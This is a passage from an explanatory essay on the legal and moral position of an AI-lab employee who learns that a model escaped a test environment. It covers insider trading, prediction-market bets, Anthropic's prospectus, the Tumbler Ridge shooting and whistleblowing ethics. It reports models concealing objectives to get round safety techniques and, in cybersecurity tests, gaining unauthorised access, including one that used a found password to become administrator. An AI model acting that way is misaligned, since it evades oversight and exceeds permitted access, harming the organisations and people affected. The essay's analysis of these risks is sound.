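Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that the investors who bought those $16 million of holdings lost just as much as they would have if Secrist had taken a bribe. He was surely right about the harm, and the majority had no good way to compensate those buyers. The majority worried that analysts would stop asking companies hard questions if any useful answer could make them liable.

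Under the ruling, if Ruth tells a regulator or a journalist about the escape and gains nothing by it, she generally hasn't committed insider trading, even if the information reaches someone who then sells shares. Her employer could still fire her or sue her for breach of confidence. The case also suggests that an investor is a bad person to tell first. Secrist's warning reached the public within a month, but by then Dirks's contacts had sold their shares to people who hadn't heard it.

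The personal-benefit test is unclear in borderline cases. If a researcher briefs a hedge fund about her lab's dangerous model and joins the fund six months later, she would have trouble convincing a jury that she had only wanted to warn people.

### Shares in other companies

Ruth might leave her lab's shares alone and sell shares in the company that makes the lab's chips. The main case about such trades is SEC v. Panuwat, and it is still unresolved. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at the drug company Medivation. In 2016, minutes after his chief executive told him that Pfizer was close to buying Medivation, he traded in Incyte, another drug company, according to the Daily Journal's *SEC trial victory in ‘shadow’ trading trial* (2024). He bet that Incyte's shares would rise when investors heard about the takeover, and they did.

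Lawyers call this kind of trade shadow trading. In April 2024 a jury took just over two hours to find him liable. The judge ordered him to pay $321,197, which was three times his profit and the maximum civil penalty. The Justice Department brought no criminal charges, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The SEC argued under the misappropriation theory that Panuwat had deceived Medivation. According to the law firm Proskauer, the SEC cited three sources of his duty: the company's insider-trading policy, a confidentiality agreement he had signed, and the duty of trust that any employee owes when an employer confides in him. The trial court found the news material to Incyte because the two companies were connected as part of a niche in the drug market, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

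Three appeals judges heard the case on 11 June 2026 and expressed doubts about both sides' arguments, according to Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). Medivation's policy banned trading on inside information in "another publicly traded company", including Medivation's significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that the list is complete and that Incyte isn't on it. The trial court thought the word "including" introduced examples. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading a "stretch", and Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was sceptical of several defence arguments. Akin's lawyers thought a new trial was the most Panuwat could hope for.

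The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Its decision will matter a great deal to AI researchers because the court covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory.

For some trades, a lab employee would have a weaker defense than Panuwat. If her employer has a policy like Medivation's, it would cover a chipmaker that supplies the lab and a cloud company that works with it, even under Panuwat's narrow reading. Software firms are harder to classify. An employee who knows that next month's model can do most of what an accounting program does might trade against the program's maker, which could be a competitor, a customer or a company with no connection to the lab. The SEC would also have to show that the secret was material to the other company, and a delay at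 one lab may hardly affect a chipmaker with many large customers.

### Preset trading plans

In 2000 the SEC added Rule 10b5-1, which says a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the seller is aware of the information when she trades. If Ruth knows about the escape, her sale meets this definition even if she would have sold anyway to pay for a new roof.

The same rule makes an exception for people who commit to trades in advance. Ruth could sign a trading plan with a broker while she held no material nonpublic information. The plan would fix the number of shares, the prices and the dates, or a formula for them, and she would have no further say. The sales could then lawfully go ahead even if she later learned something alarming.

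Some executives used to set up a plan shortly before bad news, so the SEC introduced waiting periods in 2023. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and sometimes up to 120, depending on when the company reports its results. Other employees must wait 30 days. If an ordinary employee signs on 1 September, she can first sell in early October. Changing the amount, price or timing counts as starting a new plan, with a new wait. Waiting doesn't protect her if she signed the plan the day after the escape, because she already knew about it.

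Trading plans still leave insiders a small advantage. An employee who learns good news can cancel her planned sales and keep the shares without breaking the insider-trading rule, because she hasn't traded. If she cancels often, though, the SEC may doubt that she set up her plans in good faith.

On 23 July 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic was considering making all its staff sell their shares through such plans once it went public. This would be unusual. 董's Chinese account of the report, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, cites a finding that only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade exclusively through them. It adds that Anthropic wanted its staff to keep sharing information freely after the listing. Employees would lose control over when they sell.

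The idea makes particular sense for a lab. When many employees know what the newest model did in testing, they may hold inside information, so the company has to limit either what they know or when they trade. Limiting what they know would be worse for safety, because employees can't object to a dangerous test they never hear about.

It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted the requirement. In late August, The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* still described it as something the company had considered. Anthropic did set a timetable for share sales. Dina (2026), in *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on 19 November, the first day of trading. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the company's amended filing says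 more shares may become available 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus.

That timetable doesn't rule out compulsory plans, since staff could have signed them weeks before the listing. It also doesn't override Rule 10b-5, because the dates only lift a contractual ban on selling. The end of that ban would not make it lawful for an employee who watched a model escape on day 26 to sell on day 27.

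### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the largest, have taken bets on many kinds of news, and betting on their employer's launch dates is an obvious temptation for staff at AI companies.

In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee who, according to its internal investigation, had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by Wired, adds that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts betting on OpenAI events. In the most striking cluster, 13 accounts opened in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025 bet a total of $309,486 on the launch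 date.

Someone behind the thirteen accounts probably had advance knowledge, but the figures don't show how many people used the accounts or whether any of them worked at OpenAI. An employee's flatmate or a journalist with an early copy of the press release might have known the date.

Many of these contracts may not be securities, in which case Rule 10b-5 doesn't apply. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011. It is modelled on Rule 10b-5 and also covers misappropriation. The law firm Pillsbury quotes the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, as saying in March 2026 that "a myth has spread that insider trading is permissible" on these markets.

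In April the CFTC then brought a case against a serving member of the US military for allegedly trading on classified plans for the operation to remove Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In May the CFTC and the Justice Department charged a Google employee for allegedly using confidential search data to bet on which people would be "most searched". The criminal charges against him include wire fraud and money laundering.

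The reach of commodities law is in dispute. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* says the Google case may clarify whether US agencies can police trading on foreign platforms. Appeals courts also disagree about how far states can regulate these markets, after the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada against Kalshi over sports bets (Law360's *9th Circ. Rules Against Kalshi In Sports Wager Circuit Split*). These disputes give an insider little protection, because wire-fraud law doesn't depend on whether a contract is a security or a commodity, and her employer can dismiss her whatever the courts decide. But Pillsbury notes that many companies' trading policies mention only "securities", so some employees may honestly believe that such bets are allowed.

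Defenders of informed betting say it helps everyone else. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised his site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Some scholars have long made a similar case for insider trading in shares, arguing that it makes prices accurate sooner. The argument has some appeal when applied to AI safety. A prediction market might offer contracts on whether any lab will report a model escape by March. If Ruth bought enough of these contracts to move the price from 5 cents to 40, the public would have a warning it would otherwise lack.

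The price would be a poor warning, though, because it wouldn't show which lab was involved or what had gone wrong, and outsiders could mistake a rich gambler for an informed one. Ruth would profit at the expense of people who didn't know what she knew, and she would have a reason to keep the secret until she had finished buying. Someone who had bet that no escape would be reported would have a reason to hide one. Kalshi says it bans insider trading.

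### What Ruth may do

Assume that Ruth's lab has listed its shares, that she lives in California and that nobody outside the lab knows about the escape.

| What Ruth does | Does US insider-trading law forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Sells lab shares before the escape, because of her 15% | Probably not, if she knows no other material secret |
| Sells lab shares in the week after the escape | Yes, if the escape is material |
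| Lets a plan she signed last spring sell shares that week | Generally no |
| Tells her brother, so that he can sell his lab shares | Yes, on the same condition |
| Sells a chipmaker's shares because of the escape | Unsettled |
| Bets that the lab will delay the model | Probably, under commodities or wire-fraud law |
| Tells a regulator about the escape and trades nothing | No |
| Moves house and stores food | No |

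The situation in the first row is rarer than it seems. Ruth's opinion doesn't stop her from selling, but a lab employee often knows other things that investors would care about, such as a launch date or a lost customer. This is why a company usually lets staff trade only in the weeks after it publishes results, and may require some of them to ask permission first. Permission from the lab's lawyers would help Ruth show good faith, but it wouldn't protect her if she left the escape out of her request. If she mentioned it, she would also have reported it to someone in a position to act on it.

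If she sells after the escape, her long-held opinion is a much weaker defence. She might produce three years of emails in which she puts the risk at 15% and talks about selling. But under the SEC's definition she was aware of the escape when she sold, and a judge would want to know why she chose that week. If the escape had raised her estimate to 25%, the new figure would be based partly on inside information, and selling because of it would be worse.

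The emails could matter more in a criminal trial. In United States v. Smith (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant used the inside information, not merely had it. The SEC wrote its awareness test two years later, and it is unclear how far that test changes what prosecutors in California must prove. Ruth might therefore avoid a conviction and still lose a civil case. If she sold $1 million of shares and the price fell by 20% when the news came out, she would have avoided a loss of $200,000. A court could make her hand that over and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount, for a total of up to $800,000.

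Resigning wouldn't free her to sell, because she would still know about the escape. She would have to wait until it became public or stopped mattering to investors. If the lab never disclosed it, she might not know when it had stopped mattering. A real employee in her position should ask a securities lawyer before selling anything.

Her husband could also be liable if she told him about the escape and he secretly sold lab shares from his own account. The SEC presumes that spouses owe each other a duty of trust when they share confidential information.

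Securities law doesn't restrict moving to a remote valley or stockpiling rice, because houses and rice are not securities. When Ruth sells her old house, she may have to tell the buyer about a leaking roof, but not that she is leaving because of AI. If she sells lab shares the week after the escape to pay for the new house, the share sale is unlawful regardless of how she spends the money.

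## Does a lab's prospectus warn the public in the insider's place?

Ruth's lab may already have issued its own warning. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. The main part of that statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to potential investors. If the lab has written there that its models could escape human control, Ruth might reasonably wonder whether she has anything to add.

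### Risks to whom?

SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky", which lawyers call risk factors. Harm to the public counts as a risk factor only if it would also hurt the company through damages, lost customers or new regulation.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion sees a 5% chance that criminals will use its model to do $50 billion of damage, and that courts would make the lab pay $1 billion of it. The expected damage is $2.5 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is only $50 million, or 0.005% of the company's value. If the lab also sees a 5% chance of losing a customer whose departure would cut its share price by 10%, the expected loss to shareholders from that risk is $5 billion, a hundred times as much. A lawyer drafting the prospectus would have to disclose the risk of losing the customer but could perhaps omit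 the risk of criminal misuse.

A prospectus is poorly suited to warning about extinction. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so for the purposes of a prospectus, human extinction costs them the same as an ordinary bankruptcy. Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, noted that risk factors are also meant to protect the company against lawsuits, and wondered who could sue after an extinction. The paper also found companies in older filings treating AI's broad effects on society as a source of "reputational harm".

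Some investors view the risk similarly. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, is "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures that cost money, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026).

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026. In the sentence that drew the most attention, the company says concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. They worry that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with great autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

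*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) includes other, more specific passages from the prospectus. Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also relies on those models for a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The company warned that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

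Anthropic also reported that four of its models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

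Anthropic's risk factors run to about 94 pages, a little under a third of the document. Mills gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business trouble, such as a shortage of computing power or the loss of a large customer.

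### When a warning is not enough

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact on the day it took effect. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact that SEC rules required, or one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. But they can recover only for the fall in the value of their shares, so the law does not compensate anyone for harm done by a model.

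Companies often phrase their disclosures as opinions, and the Supreme Court set the rule for such statements in Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement.

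Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that declares its conduct lawful despite its lawyers' contrary advice. She added that a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved the practice. If only Ruth thought her lab's safeguards were poor, the lab could probably leave out her view, like the junior lawyer's. But if the whole team that tested the safeguards had reported that they failed, the lab could not safely write "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without saying more.

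Companies can also be sued for writing that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described such failures only as possibilities. The Ninth Circuit let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

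The same court ruled similarly against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse users' data, but investors alleged that it already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling still binds federal trial courts in California. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had such cases in mind when they wrote that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

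Once a company's shares are on the market, saying nothing about a risk is legally safer than disclosing only part of it. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage tanks for a high-sulphur fuel oil but did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel. Its share price fell by about 41% when it revealed that customers were leaving. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue for pure silence under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another SEC rule required the company to speak. Investors can still sue over half-truths, and the Court noted that Section 11 is stricter because it covers required facts that a company leaves out of a registration statement altogether.

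A lab therefore has to disclose the most on the day its registration statement takes effect, and Ruth's model escaped after that day. Investors probably could not sue her lab under Rule 10b-5 just for keeping quiet about the escape. But if its next quarterly report repeats that its models "could" escape, they would have an argument like the one against Alphabet. Ruth could point this out to the lab's lawyers, who might listen to it more readily than to a general plea about safety.

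### Comparing the filing with what staff had said

Seven weeks before the filing, Evan Hubinger had published his estimate of more than 10%. Nolan gives Dario Amodei's estimate as between 10% and 25%. The sentence in the filing contains no number, and "within our organization" could mean a few junior engineers or the chief executive. Samuel Marks had said that senior employees were the more concerned ones, the reverse of Kagan's example.

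An investor could argue that the wording is a half-truth because it attributes to other people a concern that the company's leaders share. That argument would probably fail in court because the sentence is literally true and the estimates had been in the newspapers for weeks, where buyers could see them. It is stronger as a criticism of the company's candour than as a legal claim. The wording is at least consistent with Jacob Coxon's complaint about how senior people phrase things.

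Anthropic's filing gave more evidence than its staff had. It described what one model did with a stolen password, whereas Coxon's warning had lacked "receipts", as a reporter at Fortune (2026) put it, and Marks had mentioned escapes without describing them. Anthropic was less open about how much effort it puts into preventing such incidents. The draft that Reuters saw did not include the company's spending on safety research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Earlier in September, the company had said that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power in one sample week.

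### Was it frank?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, does not think Anthropic's prospectus warns the public in the insider's place. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that existential risk is "mentioned briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. In his view, the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, so it plays down the danger "quite a lot". He also thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is the core of the business plan. Anthropic lists it among its risks because progress could outrun the company's ability to "evaluate and safeguard new models".

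Mowshowitz is right about the grammar, but whether the filing plays down the danger depends on what it is compared with. It is mild compared with Hubinger's post but extraordinary compared with any other company's prospectus, and Mills calls it "unusually candid". The State of AI, a news site, adds that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence until it had to put its beliefs in a document that its officers and directors sign.

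The 94 pages are weaker evidence of frankness than they seem, because companies also have a legal incentive to list every risk. A disclosed risk is harder to sue over later, so the length may show only that the lawyers were thorough. Anthropic's admissions about its own products, including the break-ins and the failed safeguards, are better evidence. Customers read prospectuses too, so the company had a commercial reason to keep those passages short.

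Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes a different complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He argues that the company accounted for the harm AI might do to its shareholders but not to everyone else. He compared the filing with his register of 103 AI risks, drawn partly from court cases and investigations. Anthropic mentioned over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned workers losing their skills.

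This is mostly a complaint about securities law, which doesn't require such an account. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) acknowledges a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The idea is good, although a company writing about its own dangers would still choose most of the facts.

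Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). The buyers may have thought the warnings exaggerated, already known about them, or reasoned that avoiding the shares would not protect them from extinction.

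### What the insider can still add

OpenAI's staff cannot point to a public prospectus. The company submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but it does not appear to have published a registration statement by early December. Sam Altman called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Anthropic's draft stayed confidential for almost five months.

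Even if a lab has published a prospectus, an insider can add a probability of catastrophe. The phrase "could pose existential risks" is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in four, but a reader would want to act very differently in the two cases. Lawyers have little reason to let a company publish an estimate, since plaintiffs could quote it after any accident.

An insider may also know something specific. A regulator can do little with a general statement that models can get out of test environments. If Ruth could lawfully tell him that a model got out last Tuesday, and how long the team took to notice, he could ask for the logs.

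Disagreement inside the company is the hardest thing to find in a prospectus, because executives, lawyers and bankers have to agree on one text. An outsider who reads that "concerns have been raised" can't tell whether anyone wanted to delay a model, or who overruled them. An insider who thinks the safeguards are inadequate can say so herself, but if she adds that four of the model's six testers voted against releasing it, she is disclosing a confidential fact.

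A stock market listing may make labs less tolerant of such statements. Anthropic warned investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and a company that worries about its official statements will probably worry about its employees' posts too. But an Anthropic employee can now talk openly about the model that made itself an administrator, though she still has to be careful with any detail the company left out.

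## Is an insider morally bound to warn people?

Securities law lets Ruth keep the escape to herself as long as she doesn't trade on it. Morally, she may have to do more. Courts, government agencies and professional bodies have recognised several duties to warn, and decided who owes each one and when. None of those duties covers Ruth's 15% estimate, though some nearly cover the escape.

### Duties to warn in law and in professional codes

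The best-known US duty to warn comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a girl. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but found him rational and let him go. The head of psychiatry then ordered the staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

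The court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, for example by warning her or calling the police. Professional societies objected that therapists who predict violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save.

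That answer seems to favour Ruth, but the duty depends on a relationship. The common law generally doesn't oblige anyone to warn a stranger about what a third person may do. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. It dismissed the claim against the campus police, who had also heard about the danger, because they had no such relationship with Poddar. A lab has far more control over its model than a therapist has over a patient, so a court might one day extend the exception to labs, though extending it to one employee would be a bigger step.

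Buckner and Firestone (2000) recall in *Where the Public Peril Begins* that many observers first thought the decision was an aberration that other states would not follow. Most states now have some version of the rule, but California soon narrowed its own. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he did. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable child and a general warning to local parents would probably have done little good. If those parents had no legal claim to a warning, it is hard to see who could have one about an AI risk to everyone.

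Manufacturers owe a wider duty. Under US product liability law, they must warn of foreseeable risks that users would not expect, even if they don't know which user will get hurt. Many states also require a warning after the sale if the seller learns of a substantial risk, can reach the people affected, and can give them a warning they could act on. This duty would fit a lab that finds its released chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. But the company owes the duty, not Ruth, and nobody has bought her unreleased model. A warning on a ladder also works because the user can climb more carefully, but someone who learns that AI might kill her has no obvious way to use it more safely.

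US intelligence agencies have followed a written duty-to-warn directive since 2015. An agency that obtains "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting her, even if she is a foreigner. The agency can waive the duty in some cases, such as when a warning would endanger its sources. The duty also covers threats to groups. In March 2024 US officials warned Russia about a planned attack on crowds in Moscow, and the White House cited the duty to warn after gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there. The officials did not know the victims' names, but they knew the city, the type of target and roughly when to expect an attack. Ruth knows exactly what the model did, but not whom it might hurt or when.

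Engineers' codes are closer to the insider's situation. The US National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to hold public safety "paramount". If an engineer is overruled and this endangers life, she must notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, asks members in its 2018 code to report any signs of system risks that might cause harm. It adds that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing, but that misguided reports can also do harm.

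Under the computing code, Ruth should report an escape from a test environment, because it is plainly a sign of a system risk. The code is less helpful about her 15% estimate, because it doesn't specify how likely a harm must be, or how much experts must agree about it, before she has to report it. AI researchers don't need an engineering licence or membership of a professional body, so these codes may not bind her at all.

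### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, staff at OpenAI faced a threat more specific than Ruth's but less specific than Poddar's. The company's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody outside the company, because it saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

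On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

Accounts of who made the decision conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, says the staff who debated the question decided against a report, while The Decoder says management made that decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 complaints filed that September by people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled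 them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played a part. Bond does not quote Kwon on whether the investigators recommended a call.

OpenAI says it began loosening its referral rules before the shooting. Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had revised its criteria over the past several months. It no longer required a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before it would consider a referral. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had closed in June 2025. Solomon then asked the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).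 He later said OpenAI would review those cases, but a spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

In April, Sam Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a national threshold for reporting users to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist instead wanted companies to be more open about how they make these decisions.

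Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that month, alleging that the company kept quiet because a report would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT (Reuters, *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman*, 2026). The province also sued in September, claiming that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the deaths (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).

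OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits on 7 December. It argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens "a readily identifiable person" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). It also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Days earlier, a judge had ordered the release of her conversations (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The conversations may show whether she ever mentioned the school, which would matter under the Thompson ruling.

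The plaintiffs' claim would be new in either country. Lee notes in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that Canadian law already recognises a duty to warn for those who control a source of danger, but that no Canadian court has applied it to a technology company in this position. In a separate California suit that is closer to Tarasoff, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous and failed to warn the people named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

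OpenAI has said it would report the account today, which strongly suggests that its old threshold was too high, although it said this only after the shooting. But a lower threshold would also mean reporting more harmless people. If OpenAI flagged 1,000 equally alarming accounts a year and one user went on to kill, reporting them all would send the police after 999 people who would have hurt nobody, including some novelists. The Tarasoff court might well have accepted that many needless reports.

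The employees who debated the call in the Tumbler Ridge case had a particular suspect and a police force that could look into her. Reporting her would have been a small burden on them, and a mistake would have harmed mainly one person. Someone worried about AI in general, like Ruth with her 15%, has no suspect to report, and no authority could remove the danger with a visit. If she is wrong, the burden falls on everyone who changes their plans because of her warning. The escape is much more like the Tumbler Ridge case, because it involves one identifiable system and a few people who could shut it down or order an inspection.

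### De George's conditions

One of the dozen OpenAI employees might have thought the decision was wrong and wondered whether to call the RCMP herself. A company's duty to warn doesn't settle what an employee should do when the company refuses.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed an answer in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. He listed three conditions under which an employee may blow the whistle, and two more that, if also met, make it her duty. The table applies these conditions to Ruth.

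| De George's condition | Her 15% estimate | The escape |
|---|---|---|
| The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public | Doubtful, since she thinks a catastrophe unlikely | Doubtful, since the model has harmed nobody yet, as far as she knows |
| She has reported the danger and her moral concern to her immediate superior | She could do so tomorrow | Her manager may know of the escape, but not that she objects to the secrecy |
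| If her superior does nothing effective, she has exhausted the internal channels, up to the board if possible | Not yet | Not yet |
| *For a duty:* she has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer of a serious and likely danger | No, because experts disagree widely | The logs would prove the escape, though perhaps not the danger to the public |
| *For a duty:* she has good reason to believe that going public will bring the necessary changes, and the chance is worth the risk to her | Very little | Some, if a regulator could make the lab improve its testing |

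Read strictly, the first row would not even permit Ruth to go public. This restriction matters more for disclosing the escape than for stating her 15% estimate, because De George was writing about employees who expose their own companies. A researcher who gives her opinion of AI in general reveals no secret and needs no special permission.

Most warnings about AI catastrophe do not meet the requirements for a duty to warn. Nobody can document a catastrophe that has not happened, and experts' estimates of its probability, based on indirect evidence, range from below 0.01% to above 99%. One researcher also cannot expect to change the industry's course, because rivals would carry on even if her lab stopped. An insider who believes that millions of lives are at stake could therefore have no duty to tell anyone outside the company.

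De George had good reason to ask so much. An employee who goes public may lose her career, and he did not think morality required that sacrifice for a warning nobody would believe. He concluded that the Pinto's engineers had to report their safety concerns to management but had no duty to insist that management accept them.

His test is weak because it takes little account of how many people could die. Suppose Ruth thinks a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people is 15% likely, and a public warning from her has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it. The expected number of lives saved is 800 million × 0.15 ÷ 100,000, or 1,200. Most people would think an engineer was obliged to speak if she would lose her job but was certain to save 1,200 lives. Yet Ruth's chance of success is far too small to give her the "good reason" to expect change that the test requires.

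This calculation shouldn't settle the matter either, because Ruth would be guessing at the 1 in 100,000, and a warning might have a similar chance of making things worse. But De George's wording allows some weight for the size of the danger, since he also asks whether the chance of success is worth the risk to the employee. A smaller chance could be worth that risk if the danger is larger.

### Davis's complicity theory

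In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis argued that accounts like De George's misdescribe real whistleblowers. Many suffer terribly for speaking out, so preventing harm to strangers looks more like heroism than duty. Some reveal wrongs that physically hurt nobody, and few whistleblowers prevent the harm they fear.

Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 he argued against launching Challenger in cold weather. His managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly then told a presidential commission what had happened. He could no longer save the crew, but many people feel he was right to think he had to testify.

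Davis concluded that the duty comes from complicity, meaning that the employee's own work helps the organisation do wrong. On his account Ruth must reveal what she knows, to the public or to a suitable representative of it, if six things are true:

- She learned it through her work for the lab.
- She works there voluntarily.
- She believes that the lab, though a legitimate organisation, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
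- She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent.
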